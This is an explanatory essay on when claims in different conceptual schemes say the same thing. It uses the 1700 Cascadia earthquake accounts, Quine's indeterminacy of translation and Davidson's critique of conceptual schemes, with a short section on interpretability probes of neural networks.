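# Judging whether claims in different conceptual schemes say the same thing

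## What it is for two claims to say the same thing

Sharing the same words is neither necessary nor sufficient for two claims to report the same fact. Philosophers of language and of science have long looked for a general way to tell when two claims do. Ordinary translation is an easy case. Andrew Motte translated Isaac Newton's Latin *Principia* (1687) into English in 1729, and it would be odd, as Weatherall observes in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), to credit Motte with a new theory of physics. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's work is a harder case. In 1788 he rewrote mechanics around a function related to energy, where Newton had used forces. The two methods agree, in standard cases, about how bodies move. Whether Lagrange had a new theory or the old one in new mathematics depends on what one thinks a theory claims.

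### One earthquake, three descriptions

Descriptions of the same event differ more when the people who give them live in different communities and want different things from a description. For example, there are three very different descriptions of an earthquake in January 1700.

The Cascadia subduction zone is a fault off the Pacific coast of North America, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another. *Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake*, by Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues, summarises the seismologists' account, in which the fault broke along its whole length at about 9 p.m. on 26 January 1700, with an estimated magnitude of 9.0. The article also prints a story that Chief Louis Nookmis of the Huu-ay-aht First Nation, on Vancouver Island, told in 1964 at the age of 84. In his telling, the land shook at night and a big wave smashed into the beach. The Pachena Bay people died,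 but those who lived at House-Up-Against-Hill survived because they were on high ground.

The third description comes from Japan, which the waves reached after crossing the Pacific. According to Atwater, Musumi-Rokkaku and colleagues (2015), in *The Orphan Tsunami of 1700*, some people who wrote about the flooding there noted that nobody had felt an earthquake. Atwater and Satake (2003), in *The 1700 Cascadia Tsunami Initiated a Fatal Shipwreck in Japan*, reconstruct one accident from an official inquiry. On the morning of 28 January, "high waves" kept a rice boat from entering the river at Nakaminato, a port north-east of what is now Tokyo, so the crew anchored offshore. That evening a storm broke the anchor lines and drove the boat onto rocks, and two men died. The captain and local villagers petitioned the authorities, who made their own inspection and certified the loss of 470 bales of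 rice. *The Orphan Tsunami of 1700* explains that such a certificate could absolve a crew of responsibility and allow insurance claims.

All three claims trace back to the same fault rupture, but no two of them say the same thing. The certificate would still be true if the waves had come from Peru, and Nookmis's story could be true of a smaller earthquake.

Part of the difficulty is that the three descriptions sort the world differently. A conceptual scheme is the set of categories that a person, community or theory uses to sort and describe the world. The seismologists' scheme includes plates, faults and magnitudes, while the port officials' scheme included bales, tax-exempt rice and rice for the crew to eat. An ontology is narrower, consisting of the kinds of things that exist according to a theory or a world-model. A world-model is an agent's internal representation of its surroundings,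 used to predict and plan. People have world-models, and an AI system can have one in this sense too.

An AI therefore faces this question when it compares what people have written, for instance when someone asks whether the certificate and the story concern the same waves. It also faces the question when its own world-model changes. Suppose its designers told it to keep boats away from "high waves", and its early model had a single category with that name. A later model might separate ocean swell, tsunamis and the outflow at river mouths. Atwater and Satake think the waves off Nakaminato were probably ocean waves that met the tsunami's outflow, a combination that doesn't fit any one of these categories. The AI would then have to work out which conditions in the new model the old instruction was about.

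### Seven standards

A person might require two claims to share their evidence, truth value, reference, truth conditions, inferential role, sense or structure. These requirements run roughly from loosest to strictest, though the order doesn't hold in several places.

Two claims share their evidence when every observation that counts for or against one counts equally for or against the other. When this holds between whole theories, philosophers of science call it empirical equivalence. In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory, particles always have precise positions, while in the standard formulation they never do. Most physicists and philosophers who have studied the matter think the two theories make the same predictions. So the two claims about position, each taken with the rest of its theory, have the same evidence behind them, even though they cannot both be true.

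Some philosophers, including Hans Reichenbach, thought two theories were equivalent if they made the same predictions. One motive was positivism, the view that a claim nobody could verify or prove has no meaning, which would make the dispute over positions empty. Clark Glymour disagreed, arguing that theories make claims beyond their predictions and that two theories cannot both be right if those further claims conflict. He proposed a stricter test, definitional equivalence, under which each theory's vocabulary must be definable in the other's, and translating there and back must return the original. Even the looser standard is harder to apply than it looks, because theories may need some translation before their predictions can be compared. Weatherall points out that showing Bohmian mechanics matches the standard theory requires reinterpreting every measurement of any quantity as a measurement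 of position.

The truth-value standard requires only that both claims be true or both be false. "Two sailors died off Nakaminato in January 1700" and "nine is odd" meet it, but they fail the evidence standard, because nobody would look for evidence about the sailors in arithmetic. The pair about particles meets the evidence standard but not the truth-value standard, so neither standard is stricter than the other.

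Reference is what a word picks out in the world. An argument by the logician Alonzo Church, now known as the slingshot, challenges the idea of extending reference to whole sentences, so that two sentences match when they pick out the same fact. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* starts with any true sentence S, such as the one about the sailors, and the set of all things x such that x = x and S is false. Since S is true, nothing belongs to the set, so "that set is the empty set" is true, and it is logically equivalent to S. Replacing "that set" with another name for the same thing gives "the empty set is the empty set". If logically equivalent sentences have the same reference, and swapping two names for one thing doesn't change a sentence's reference, then the sentence about the sailors refers to the same thing as a triviality about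 sets, and so does every other true sentence.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the two assumptions. Accepting it means comparing reference word by word, because the reference of a whole sentence is then just its truth value. "Nine is greater than seven" and "the number of planets is greater than seven" match on this comparison if Pluto counts as a planet, as it does in the philosophers' example, but they differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* notes that if they meant the same, earlier scientists could have counted the planets by analysing language, when in fact they needed astronomy.

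The two sentences in that pair have different truth conditions, the circumstances under which a sentence is true. If the solar system had six planets, the first sentence would still be true but the second would not. The logician Rudolf Carnap made this idea exact in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics* describes how. A state-description contains, for every simple sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation, so it fully describes one way things could be. The range of a sentence is the set of state-descriptions in which it holds. Carnap calls what we understand when we understand an expression its intension. Two sentences have the same intension exactly when they have the same range.

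A language with only two simple sentences, "the land shook" and "a wave came", has four state-descriptions. "If the land shook, a wave came" holds in all of them except the one where the land shook and no wave came. "If no wave came, the land did not shake" also fails only in that one, so the two sentences have the same range.

This is another exception to the order, because two claims can have the same truth conditions without referring to the same things. "The land shook" and "the land shook, and nine is nine" hold in the same circumstances, but only the second mentions a number. The main reason to want a stricter criterion is that this one makes all logical truths equivalent. Every logical truth holds in every state-description, so they all have the same range, and "if the land shook, the land shook" counts as equivalent to a theorem that takes fifty pages to prove.

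Inferential role is what a sentence follows from and what follows from it, including what it commits people to do. Without those commitments, it would add nothing to range, since two sentences with the same range have the same logical consequences. At Nakaminato, both the petition and the certificate mention the "high waves", and the same circumstances would make the remark true in each. But when the captain makes it, it is one side's account, whereas when the officials endorse it, it can help to clear the crew. One could reasonably object that the content is the same and that the difference is between two acts, petitioning and certifying.

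Two claims about the rice meet this standard but fail the next. Two and a half bales made one koku, a unit of volume, so 470 bales are 188 koku. Given the conversion, "the boat lost 470 bales" and "the boat lost 188 koku" support the same conclusions and the same insurance claim. But a clerk who had not yet done the division could accept one and doubt the other.

The example of the clerk applies Frege's test. The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. Under the test, two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both could accept one and doubt the other. The test is better at finding differences than at ruling them out, since failing to imagine such a person is weak evidence that none could exist. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could accept "a wave struck the village" and doubt "the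 village was struck by a wave".

Those two sentences fail the strictest standard, sameness of structure. Carnap needed this standard for reports of belief, where sameness of range is too loose because a person can believe the triviality without believing the fifty-page theorem. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic when they are built in the same way from corresponding parts and each part has the same intension as its counterpart. "Lawyers are wealthy" and "attorneys are wealthy" meet this standard, but the sentences about the wave do not, because "struck" and "was struck by" have different intensions. As Church (1954) states Carnap's analysis in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, two sentences express the same belief if and only if they are intensionally isomorphic.

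### Trouble at the strict end

In 1950 the philosopher Benson Mates found a problem with this. The sentence "nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy" is surely true. But if we change the last "lawyers" to "attorneys", the new sentence is false, because some philosophers do doubt that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy. They think a person could hold one belief without the other, and their doubt makes the new sentence false whether or not they are right. The two sentences are intensionally isomorphic, so a pair that meets the strictest standard on the list seems to fail one of the loosest, sameness of truth value.

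Hilary Putnam responded by looking for a subtler principle about when synonyms can replace each other. Church defended the old principle, using "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" as his example. German has no single word for a fortnight, so a translator has to translate both of Mates's sentences into the same German sentence. In German, "Mates doubts the one and does not doubt the other" therefore contradicts itself. Since it cannot matter which language we reason in, Church concluded that Mates had no such doubt. He held that Mates really doubted a claim about English words, namely that whoever fits the English phrase containing "fourteen days" also fits the one containing "fortnight".

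Tyler Burge objected in 1978 that the doubt about words is the same as the original doubt, because it is a truism that someone fits the phrase "is an attorney" if and only if that person is an attorney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the objection because the truism is available only to someone who knows what the English phrase means. That reply seems right about a man who thinks "attorney" means law student. It helps Church less against Mates, who knew what both words meant, and the same entry concedes that Church never explained how someone who understands English could have the doubt about words. So sense and structure do not always match either. The sentences about the wave have the same sense but different structures, and if Mates is right, "lawyer" and "attorney" have the same structure but different senses.

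### Purpose, and the answers short of "equivalent"

Because the standards for sameness don't form a single ranking, someone has to choose one, and the sensible choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. Atwater and Satake's title describes the shipwreck as initiated by the tsunami. *The Orphan Tsunami of 1700*, which they also co-wrote, lists the same wreck as an accident "caused mainly by a storm". A historian compiling the tsunami's effects can treat the two descriptions as one entry, but an insurer whose policy covered storms and excluded tsunamis could not.

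Two translations of Nookmis's recording also show that whether claims are equivalent depends on the purpose of comparing them. Ludwin and colleagues report that the published version was too garbled to yield a date, and that Robert Dennis, a co-author and Nookmis's grandson, found enough in a new translation to place the event between 1640 and 1740. A coastal planner could learn from either version that great waves can follow shaking there. McKendy (2018), in *The Mystery of the Missing Village*, quotes a seismologist who says that historical information of this sort is used in the hazard models behind Canada's building code. Only the new translation can help date the earthquake. The purpose sets the standard for equivalence, but a pair of claims usually either meets that standard or does not, so equivalence is not a matter of taste.

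When two claims do not say the same thing, calling them "different" is often too crude, because one may contain the other. "A magnitude 9 earthquake shook Pachena Bay at 9 p.m." contains "the land shook at night". The first cannot be true while the second is false or, in Carnap's terms, the range of the first lies wholly inside the range of the second.

Two claims may also overlap, as the seismologists' account and Nookmis's story do. Both imply that a strong earthquake hit the coast at night, but only the seismologists give a fault and a magnitude, and only Nookmis tells who died and who lived. Overlap is harder to define than containment, because any two claims A and B share at least one consequence, "A or B". So calling two claims overlapping requires judging that what they share is substantial. The certificate and Nookmis's story share a cause, but it is hard to find a substantial claim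 that they have in common.

The remaining possibility is that no fact settles the matter, which is different from not knowing the answer. Many coastal stories tell of a fight between Thunderbird and Whale, and nobody can date them. If one of them preserves the memory of a particular earthquake, there is a fact about which earthquake it was, even if the evidence is gone. W. V. O. Quine made a much stronger claim about translation. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes his view that rival translations of a language can fit everything its speakers do, and that nothing objective makes one of them correct. On his view, even a translator who knew every relevant fact could not say which translation was correct, because there is no further meaning to know.

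## Quine: what a translator's evidence leaves open

Quine reached this view by asking how anyone could translate a language from scratch. In 1960 he imagined a linguist trying to translate a language unrelated to any known one, with no dictionary and no bilingual speakers to help. He called this task radical translation. The linguist's only evidence is what the speakers say, how they behave and what happens around them.

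That limit comes from Quine's general outlook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he held that philosophy has no standpoint of its own from which to judge science, and that observers must be able to check evidence together. He thought meaning was worth explaining but too unclear to explain anything else, so his linguist cannot begin by asking whether two sentences have the same meaning.

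### From remarks to a manual

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation of the whole remark. Listening for more remarks is a poor test of this translation, because people don't say everything they would agree to. The speaker might also have agreed to the local sentence for "Animal" without saying it. So the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

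Quine's linguist needs to know which answers mean yes and no. Suppose people answer with "evet" or "yok". The linguist repeats their own remarks back to them and, if they mostly reply "evet", takes it to mean yes. If that guess is wrong, the later steps will probably go badly and the linguist can start over.

Quine used assent and dissent to define stimulus meaning, a stand-in for meaning. He took a visual stimulation to be a pattern of light reaching the eyes over some short period. A stimulation belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, if the speaker would dissent from the sentence after some other stimulation, but would assent if this one then followed and the linguist asked again. The negative stimulus meaning contains the stimulations that would switch the answer from assent to dissent in the same way, and the stimulus meaning is the pair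 of these two sets. Quine chose light patterns rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match well if roughly the same stimulations would prompt the speaker to assent to one and the linguist to assent to the other. The match won't be perfect. Quine imagines a local fly that keeps near rabbits. A speaker who sees the fly above moving grass may assent to "Gavagai?", while a linguist who has never heard of the fly would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine thought no experiment could determine whether the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or just something that speakers know about rabbits.

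Some sentences depend on background knowledge much more than others. Nearly everyone looking at the same red cloth will assent to "Red?", but whether they assent to "Bachelor?" on seeing a man's face depends on what they know about him. Quine called a sentence observational to the extent that its stimulus meaning is the same for different speakers, and his linguist translates the most observational sentences first. He later decided that the linguist didn't need to compare stimulations. In *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a teaching handout of his later remarks, the linguist just notices that people say "Gavagai" where the linguist might have said "Rabbit" in their position.

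Translators can also use assent and dissent to identify some logical words. If adding a word to any short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent, the word works like "not". A word that joins sentences works like "and" if people assent to the combined sentence exactly when they would assent to each part. A translation on which people calmly accept "it is raining and it is not raining" is therefore probably wrong. Rejecting it on those grounds is an early use of charity, the rule of interpreting speakers so that most of their beliefs come out true and coherent.

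For most other sentences the linguist has to guess. The linguist cuts familiar sentences into recurring parts, treats the parts as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a translation manual, a complete pairing of the sentences of one language with those of another. The manual covers countless sentences that no stimulation would test, such as claims about gods or atoms. The linguist can ask people about those sentences, but needs the manual to interpret the answers.

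### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Quine had two arguments that different translation manuals could fit all the evidence. One, which he called pressing from below, concerns single words. Even if the sentence "Gavagai" matches "Rabbit", the word "gavagai" might refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are some of its parts and one of its stages, and anyone who points to the rabbit also points to those.

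The linguist can try to find out what "gavagai" refers to by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to refer to the whole rabbit, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist had to assume that a certain expression means "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same animal as", a speaker who was talking about parts would also say yes. Counting doesn't settle the question either, because when the speaker says there is one gavagai in the grass, a rival linguist can take the word for "one" to mean "parts of one animal". A rival who thinks "gavagai" refers to stages of a rabbit would translate "is the same as" as "is a stage of the same animal as". Quine concluded that nothing makes one of these translation manuals right about what "gavagai" refers to.

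Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the manual that translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" would have trouble with adjectives. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, illustrates this with the word for "white". If the word is true only of white things, a brown rabbit's white foot counts as a white gavagai, although speakers would deny seeing one. If it is true only of parts of white rabbits, it wrongly excludes white houses. If it is true of parts of any white thing, the first problem returns, because the foot is itself a white thing, so its parts count as white gavagais.

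The translator could avoid this problem by using a separate rule for combining "white" with each noun, so that "white gavagai" is true of the parts of a white rabbit and "white house" is true of a white house. The brown rabbit's foot then no longer counts as a white gavagai. Quine could accept this, because he allowed manuals to translate a word differently in different contexts. But Jerry Fodor found a similar problem with nouns. Any undetached part of a rabbit's ear is also an undetached part of the rabbit, so the manual seems to make "something is both a rabbit and an ear" true. The translator then has to adjust the translation of "both" as well.

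Evans thought that a theory of a language should be simple, so he would count each adjustment against the translation manual. Quine agreed that linguists should prefer simpler manuals, but only for practical reasons. He denied that a manual's simplicity showed what speakers were referring to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway side with Quine, because a translator can always adjust the manual again. It is easier to believe that such adjustments will work for one sentence than for a whole language. Williams builds rival interpretations for a fragment of English that includes tense, and does not believe anyone could prove that these interpretations agree on every sentence.

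Experiments on children raise a different doubt. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke reported in 1991 that two-year-olds who heard a new word for a solid object applied it to another object of the same shape in a different material, and not to pieces of the original material. Other researchers have found that children usually take a new word to name a whole object rather than one of its parts. Quine had said linguists could reasonably expect short words to name whole things, but warned them not to mistake this for a law about how people speak. The experiments suggest something like such a law may exist. Still, they don't rule out his rival manual. A child who used the word for undetached parts of things with that shape would make the same choice, because the second object has undetached parts and the loose pieces are detached.

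### Swapping what every name refers to

Quine later gave a more general argument about reference, using what he called a proxy function, a rule that pairs each object with one object and never pairs two objects with the same one. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, uses an example from the philosopher Robert Kirk in which the function f pairs London with Mount Everest, Everest with the Moon, and the Moon with London.

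We can reinterpret the names so that "London" refers to Everest, "Everest" refers to the Moon and "the Moon" refers to London. To compensate, we reinterpret "is foggy" so that it is true of whatever f pairs with a foggy thing, where f pairs each name's old referent with its new one. If London is foggy today and Everest and the Moon are not, then the new predicate is true only of Everest among the three, because f pairs London with Everest.

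| Sentence | Usual reading | New reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "London is foggy" | London is foggy | Everest is the partner of a foggy thing | True |
| "Everest is foggy" | Everest is foggy | The Moon is the partner of a foggy thing | False |
| "The Moon is foggy" | The Moon is foggy | London is the partner of a foggy thing | False |

This works for any objects and any predicate. Let a be the object that a name usually refers to, and let F be the set of foggy things. On the new reading, the name refers to f(a), and the predicate is true of the members of f(F), the set of partners of things in F. Because f never gives two objects the same partner, f(a) is in f(F) exactly when a is in F. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, whichever things are foggy, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "something is". Quine claimed that the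 sentences would also keep their links to observation and to each other.

Reynolds objects that someone who became convinced that Everest had never existed would still assent to "London is foggy" on foggy days, but would stop assenting to a translation that mentions London's partner. The translation also supports extra conclusions, such as that London has a partner. So by Quine's own standards of evidence, it is a worse translation than the usual one. This is a good objection to Quine's argument, because he treated evidence about what words refer to as evidence about how to translate sentences. It does not affect the mathematical point that knowing which sentences are true is not enough to determine what their words refer to.

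Many philosophers would add that London, unlike Everest, is among the causes of people's talk about London. Williams points out that this reply is much weaker against the rabbit example, because rabbits, their parts and their stages are all in the same place and have similar causal connections with speakers. However, the rabbit example lacks the proof that truth values stay the same.

David Lewis proposed a constraint based on naturalness rather than causes. He held that some things and properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities in the world, and that this makes them more eligible for words to refer to. When two interpretations fit speakers' use of a language equally well, the one with more natural referents is correct. This easily rules out Kirk's example, since partners of foggy things needn't resemble each other. It also counts against arbitrary chunks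 of rabbit. It does less to rule out rabbit stages, which have edges as sharp as those of rabbits. Quine would probably have called naturalness another of the translator's preferences, but Lewis thought the similarities existed whether or not a translator cared about them.

### From rival physics to rival translations

Readers tried to refute Quine by solving the rabbit example, and he came to think it had received too much attention. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he gave a separate argument about whole sentences, which he called "pressing from above". Its premise is that two physical theories can contradict each other and still agree with every possible observation. He later dropped the requirement that the theories contradict each other, requiring only that neither reduce term by term to the other. In 1975 he proposed a criterion for when two such theories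 count as the same theory.

Bohmian mechanics and the standard formulation of quantum theory can illustrate the argument. Suppose a linguist who accepts the standard formulation is translating a physicist who writes in an unknown language. The linguist starts by matching observation sentences, such as reports of marks on a screen. To translate the theoretical sentences, the linguist needs analytical hypotheses, which are tested mainly by whether the observation sentences still match. Both theories predict the same marks, so if Quine is right, the linguist might be able to translate the physicist either as saying that particles always have precise positions or as denying it.

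New experiments would not help the linguist choose between the two theories, because both predict the same results. Nor would asking the physicist about theory, since the answers would be in the language the linguist is trying to translate. Quine grants that one translation might be more direct, which would be a reason to choose it, or that both might be so cumbersome that the linguist would decide the physicist held neither theory. But he thinks the two could work about equally well, and the linguist would then just keep whichever came first.

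How much indeterminacy in translation follows depends on how much observation leaves open in physics. Someone who thinks observation leaves open only the most speculative theories has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those theories. Quine thought the indeterminacy extended to ordinary talk about ordinary bodies. He did not offer two complete rival translation manuals for a real language, which would have meant translating the whole language twice, so his readers have to judge whether such manuals could exist.

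Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that this is ordinary scientific uncertainty. Theories in every science go beyond their data, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. On this view, a linguist should choose the best theory of a language and take it to be true, as a physicist does.

Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between the two cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference is that when we accept a theory of nature, we take it to settle the physical facts, but we are still free to translate the foreign physicist as believing either theory. Quine held that physical facts settle every real question, so if they don't settle this one, there is no fact about which translation is correct. Martin and Smith (1974) separate this claim from his view that what exists is relative to a background theory. One could accept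 that relativity about what exists and still think that, given a background theory, only one translation is correct.

Quine's argument is weakest in its claim that all the physical facts together leave translation open. His linguist uses facts about assent and dissent, which are a small part of the physical facts about a person. Kirk presses this as a dilemma. If Quine assumes that matching observation sentences exhausts the facts about translation, he has already assumed indeterminacy, and the point about rival physics adds nothing. If he doesn't assume it, he hasn't shown that there is no fact about which translation is right. So Chomsky's objection still has force for anyone who thinks there are facts in the brain about what a speaker means.

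### Looking inside the speaker

Quine's thesis applies to one's own language too, so it implies that even the speaker doesn't know what "gavagai" refers to. In *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* he imagines translating an English sentence into the foreign language with one manual and back into English with another. The result can be a different English sentence, even though both manuals fit everything people do. Critics including John Searle think this is a reason to reject the thesis, since people surely know whether they mean rabbits or rabbit parts.

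Quine did not expect brain science to settle what the translator's evidence leaves open. He thought it was misleading to picture the mind as a black box with the answer inside. He accepted that every real difference between mental states may have a physical mechanism behind it, but saw no reason to expect one for every distinction we can put into words. A bilingual's brain presumably stores some pairing of sentences from the two languages, but Quine argued that another bilingual's brain could store a different pairing even if both people used each language in exactly the same way.

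Researchers can examine an artificial neural network much more closely than a brain. They can record its activations (the numbers its units compute) and change them to see what happens. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for using this access to work out what an AI system believes and wants. It cites philosophical work on radical interpretation alongside experiments on language models.

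Two of the experiments it cites used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, then recovered the positions of the discs using a probe, a small model trained to read a property from the network's activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler kind of probe was enough if they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, so both fit the same moves. The activations gave a reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" that the moves alone did not.

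Internal access can therefore provide evidence that behaviour does not. If the foreign physicist were a network and tracked a precise position for every particle throughout its calculations, that would be evidence for the Bohmian translation. Quine's linguist cannot use such evidence, but using it is compatible with Quine's view that physical facts settle every real question.

Activations can also leave a choice open. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find out what a language model treats as true without telling their probe which statements were true. The probe takes the activations for a statement and for its negation, and gives each a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the two numbers to add up to 1, with one close to 0 and the other close to 1. Swapping the numbers, say from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, meets these conditions equally well. So the probe can sort statements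 into two groups, but someone has to decide which group is the true one, for instance by checking a few statements already known to be true or false. This is the same problem as with a proxy function, except that the swap is between true and false.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates the indeterminacy of translation as a problem about world-models. In its framework, one function determines what an agent tries to estimate and another extracts the agent's representation of the current state. Different combinations of the two can fit the same sequence of observations, so the observations do not reveal which combination an agent has. That describes the linguist's shortage of evidence well. But an agent in this framework has one particular combination, and inspecting the agent might reveal which. This is closer to Chomsky's view of the problem than to Quine's claim that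 there is no fact to find.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that an expression has meaning only if speakers' intentions and other attitudes fix its interpretation, and that language models lack the right intentions. If so, a researcher who wants to know what a model's words mean should first look for intentions. But intentions are themselves about things, so a researcher who found one in the model's activations would still need a reason to say that it was about rabbits and not rabbit stages.

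Reading a speaker's internal states would probably reduce the freedom that Quine's argument about physics depends on, because rival theories can require different calculations. It would help much less in settling what single words refer to. To settle reference, an interpreter needs a principle about it, such as Lewis's or a causal one, and a linguist who has only behavioural evidence could use the same principle.

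## Davidson: whether an untranslatable scheme is possible

Quine's linguist ends up with too many translations. Quine's student Donald Davidson considered the opposite possibility, that a community might sort the world so differently from us that we could not translate what its members say. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974) argues that we cannot make sense of this possibility. Davidson had in mind the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that Hopi contained a metaphysics too alien to match up with English, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds". Davidson pointed out that Whorf explained Hopi sentences in English, and that Kuhn described older science in modern terms. This is awkward for Whorf and Kuhn but doesn't refute them, since a writer can explain a good deal about a language without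 being able to translate all of it. Davidson's general argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Conceptual schemes go with languages. People share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages, so a scheme amounts to a set of intertranslatable languages.
2. Two schemes therefore differ only if translation between their languages fails, either totally or in part.
3. If translation fails totally, we need some other reason to count what the speakers are doing as speech.
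4. The reason philosophers usually give is that the speakers' language organizes reality or experience, or that it fits reality or experience.
5. Only a collection of things can have an organization, and a language that picks out the things in the collection must be a lot like ours.
6. Fitting all the evidence is the same as being true, and we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation.
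7. So we cannot make sense of total failure.
8. If translation fails only in part, an interpreter has to work out what the speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and can start only by assuming that they are mostly right.
9. When the speakers still seem to disagree with us, no general principle settles whether their concepts differ from ours or only their beliefs.
10. So partial failure gives no clear meaning to "different schemes" either.

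Davidson thought that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he did not conclude that all people share one scheme.

### Total failure

A quicker argument against total failure of translation is that if we could not interpret an activity at all, nothing could show us that it was speech. Davidson believed this, but thought that asserting it outright would just make translatability part of the definition of a language.

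He was right to want more. Scholars were sure that the marks on Linear B tablets, from Bronze Age Greece and Crete, were writing long before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. They could pick out the numerals, and in the 1940s Alice Kober found patterns in the word endings. So people can have good evidence that something is language before they can translate any of it. But that is different from finding a language that nobody could translate, and Linear B turned out to record an early form of Greek.

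Davidson considers whether a series of translations could lead to an untranslatable language. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. This could happen if each translation were good enough but lost a little. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

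This reply is less convincing for a longer chain. If there were fifty languages between English and Plutonian, speakers of each neighbouring pair could check the translation between their two languages by talking to each other. We could not check the whole chain, but we would have some reason to trust it.

Davidson then turns to the idea that a language is whatever organizes the world or our experience of it. Someone who organizes a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it, and would not know how to organize the closet itself without touching its contents. In the same way, a language can only organize a world that already contains separate things. Two languages may group those things differently, and one may lack a word the other has, but we can say so only because both pick out many of the same things. If a language instead organizes experiences, such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe,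 we still have to tell one experience from another in familiar ways.

The idea of fitting applies to whole sentences. A theory can fit the evidence collected so far and still be false, so Davidson considers all possible evidence, past, present and future. He argues that a theory fitting all of it is simply true. A scheme different from ours would then be "largely true but not translatable".

Davidson argues that this phrase is no help, using a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for any theory of truth for a language. The theory must imply, for every sentence of the language, a statement such as "'Der Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The left side names the German sentence and the right side translates it. There would be nothing to write on the right side for an untranslatable sentence.

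This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Tarski's test applies to one language at a time, and Davidson grants that it does not define truth in general. It does show that we need a translation to state the truth conditions of a particular foreign sentence. But someone could accept that and still think they understood the bare claim that people they cannot interpret say many true things.

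If Davidson is right, we should also give up the idea that made alien schemes seem possible, which is that a scheme is applied to raw content outside every scheme. He called this division between scheme and content the third dogma of empiricism because Quine had already attacked two others.

### False belief or different concept

Partial failure of translation is more realistic than total failure. Davidson's interpreter starts with slightly richer evidence than Quine's linguist had, because the interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true and when. The interpreter also relates those sentences to events such as rain, rather than to the light patterns that Quine's linguist compared. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. The interpreter guesses that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining,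 then checks the guess on other days and against other sentences containing the same words.

People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. The interpreter knows neither, so cannot work out one from the other. Following the principle of charity, the interpreter provisionally assumes that the speaker is right, for example about whether it is raining, and works out the meaning from there. Davidson says that charity "is forced on us", since we could not start interpreting without it.

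Davidson's principle of charity does not require people to be right about everything. Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, stresses that most of the agreement Davidson needs is about trivial matters, such as whether there is a cat on the table. People can disagree about gods or justice if they agree about enough such matters.

Davidson illustrates the problem with ketches and yawls, boats that have a smaller mast behind the main one. The smaller mast is in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. A ketch sails past, and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have a false belief about this boat, or she may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch, in which case what she said is true.

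Further evidence can favour either reading. If the boat is far off, and she says "Oh, it's a ketch" when it turns and she sees the mast properly, she probably made a mistake about the boat. If she has a clear view, says correctly where the mast stands, and calls every boat of that design a yawl, she probably uses the word differently. Knowing what she calls the boats we call yawls would also help.

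But suppose she describes the mast correctly, calls the boat a yawl, and then reads a sailing manual and says, "I've been wrong about yawls for years." She may have had our concept all along and a false belief about where a yawl's mast goes, or she may have had a different concept and just replaced it with the manual's. It is hard to think of anything else she could say or do that would settle which explanation is right.

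So Davidson seems right that there is no general line between a difference of concept and a difference of belief, though there can still be many clear cases. Anyone who insists that the friend with the clear view was mistaken about the boat has to suppose that she misjudges every mast yet happens to describe every mast correctly. Davidson says that reinterpreting her word is more plausible when her view is good.

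Charity alone doesn't decide the case, because on either reading we and the friend still agree about the sea, the sails and almost everything else. Dresner argues more generally that if one interpretation finds enough agreement, a slightly different one will too. He also discusses Steve Fuller's objection that nobody knows how to count agreements. Davidson answered that interpreters can make particular decisions without counting beliefs. That seems true, but the decision about the yawl then depends on what we know about eyesight, distance and how people learn words.

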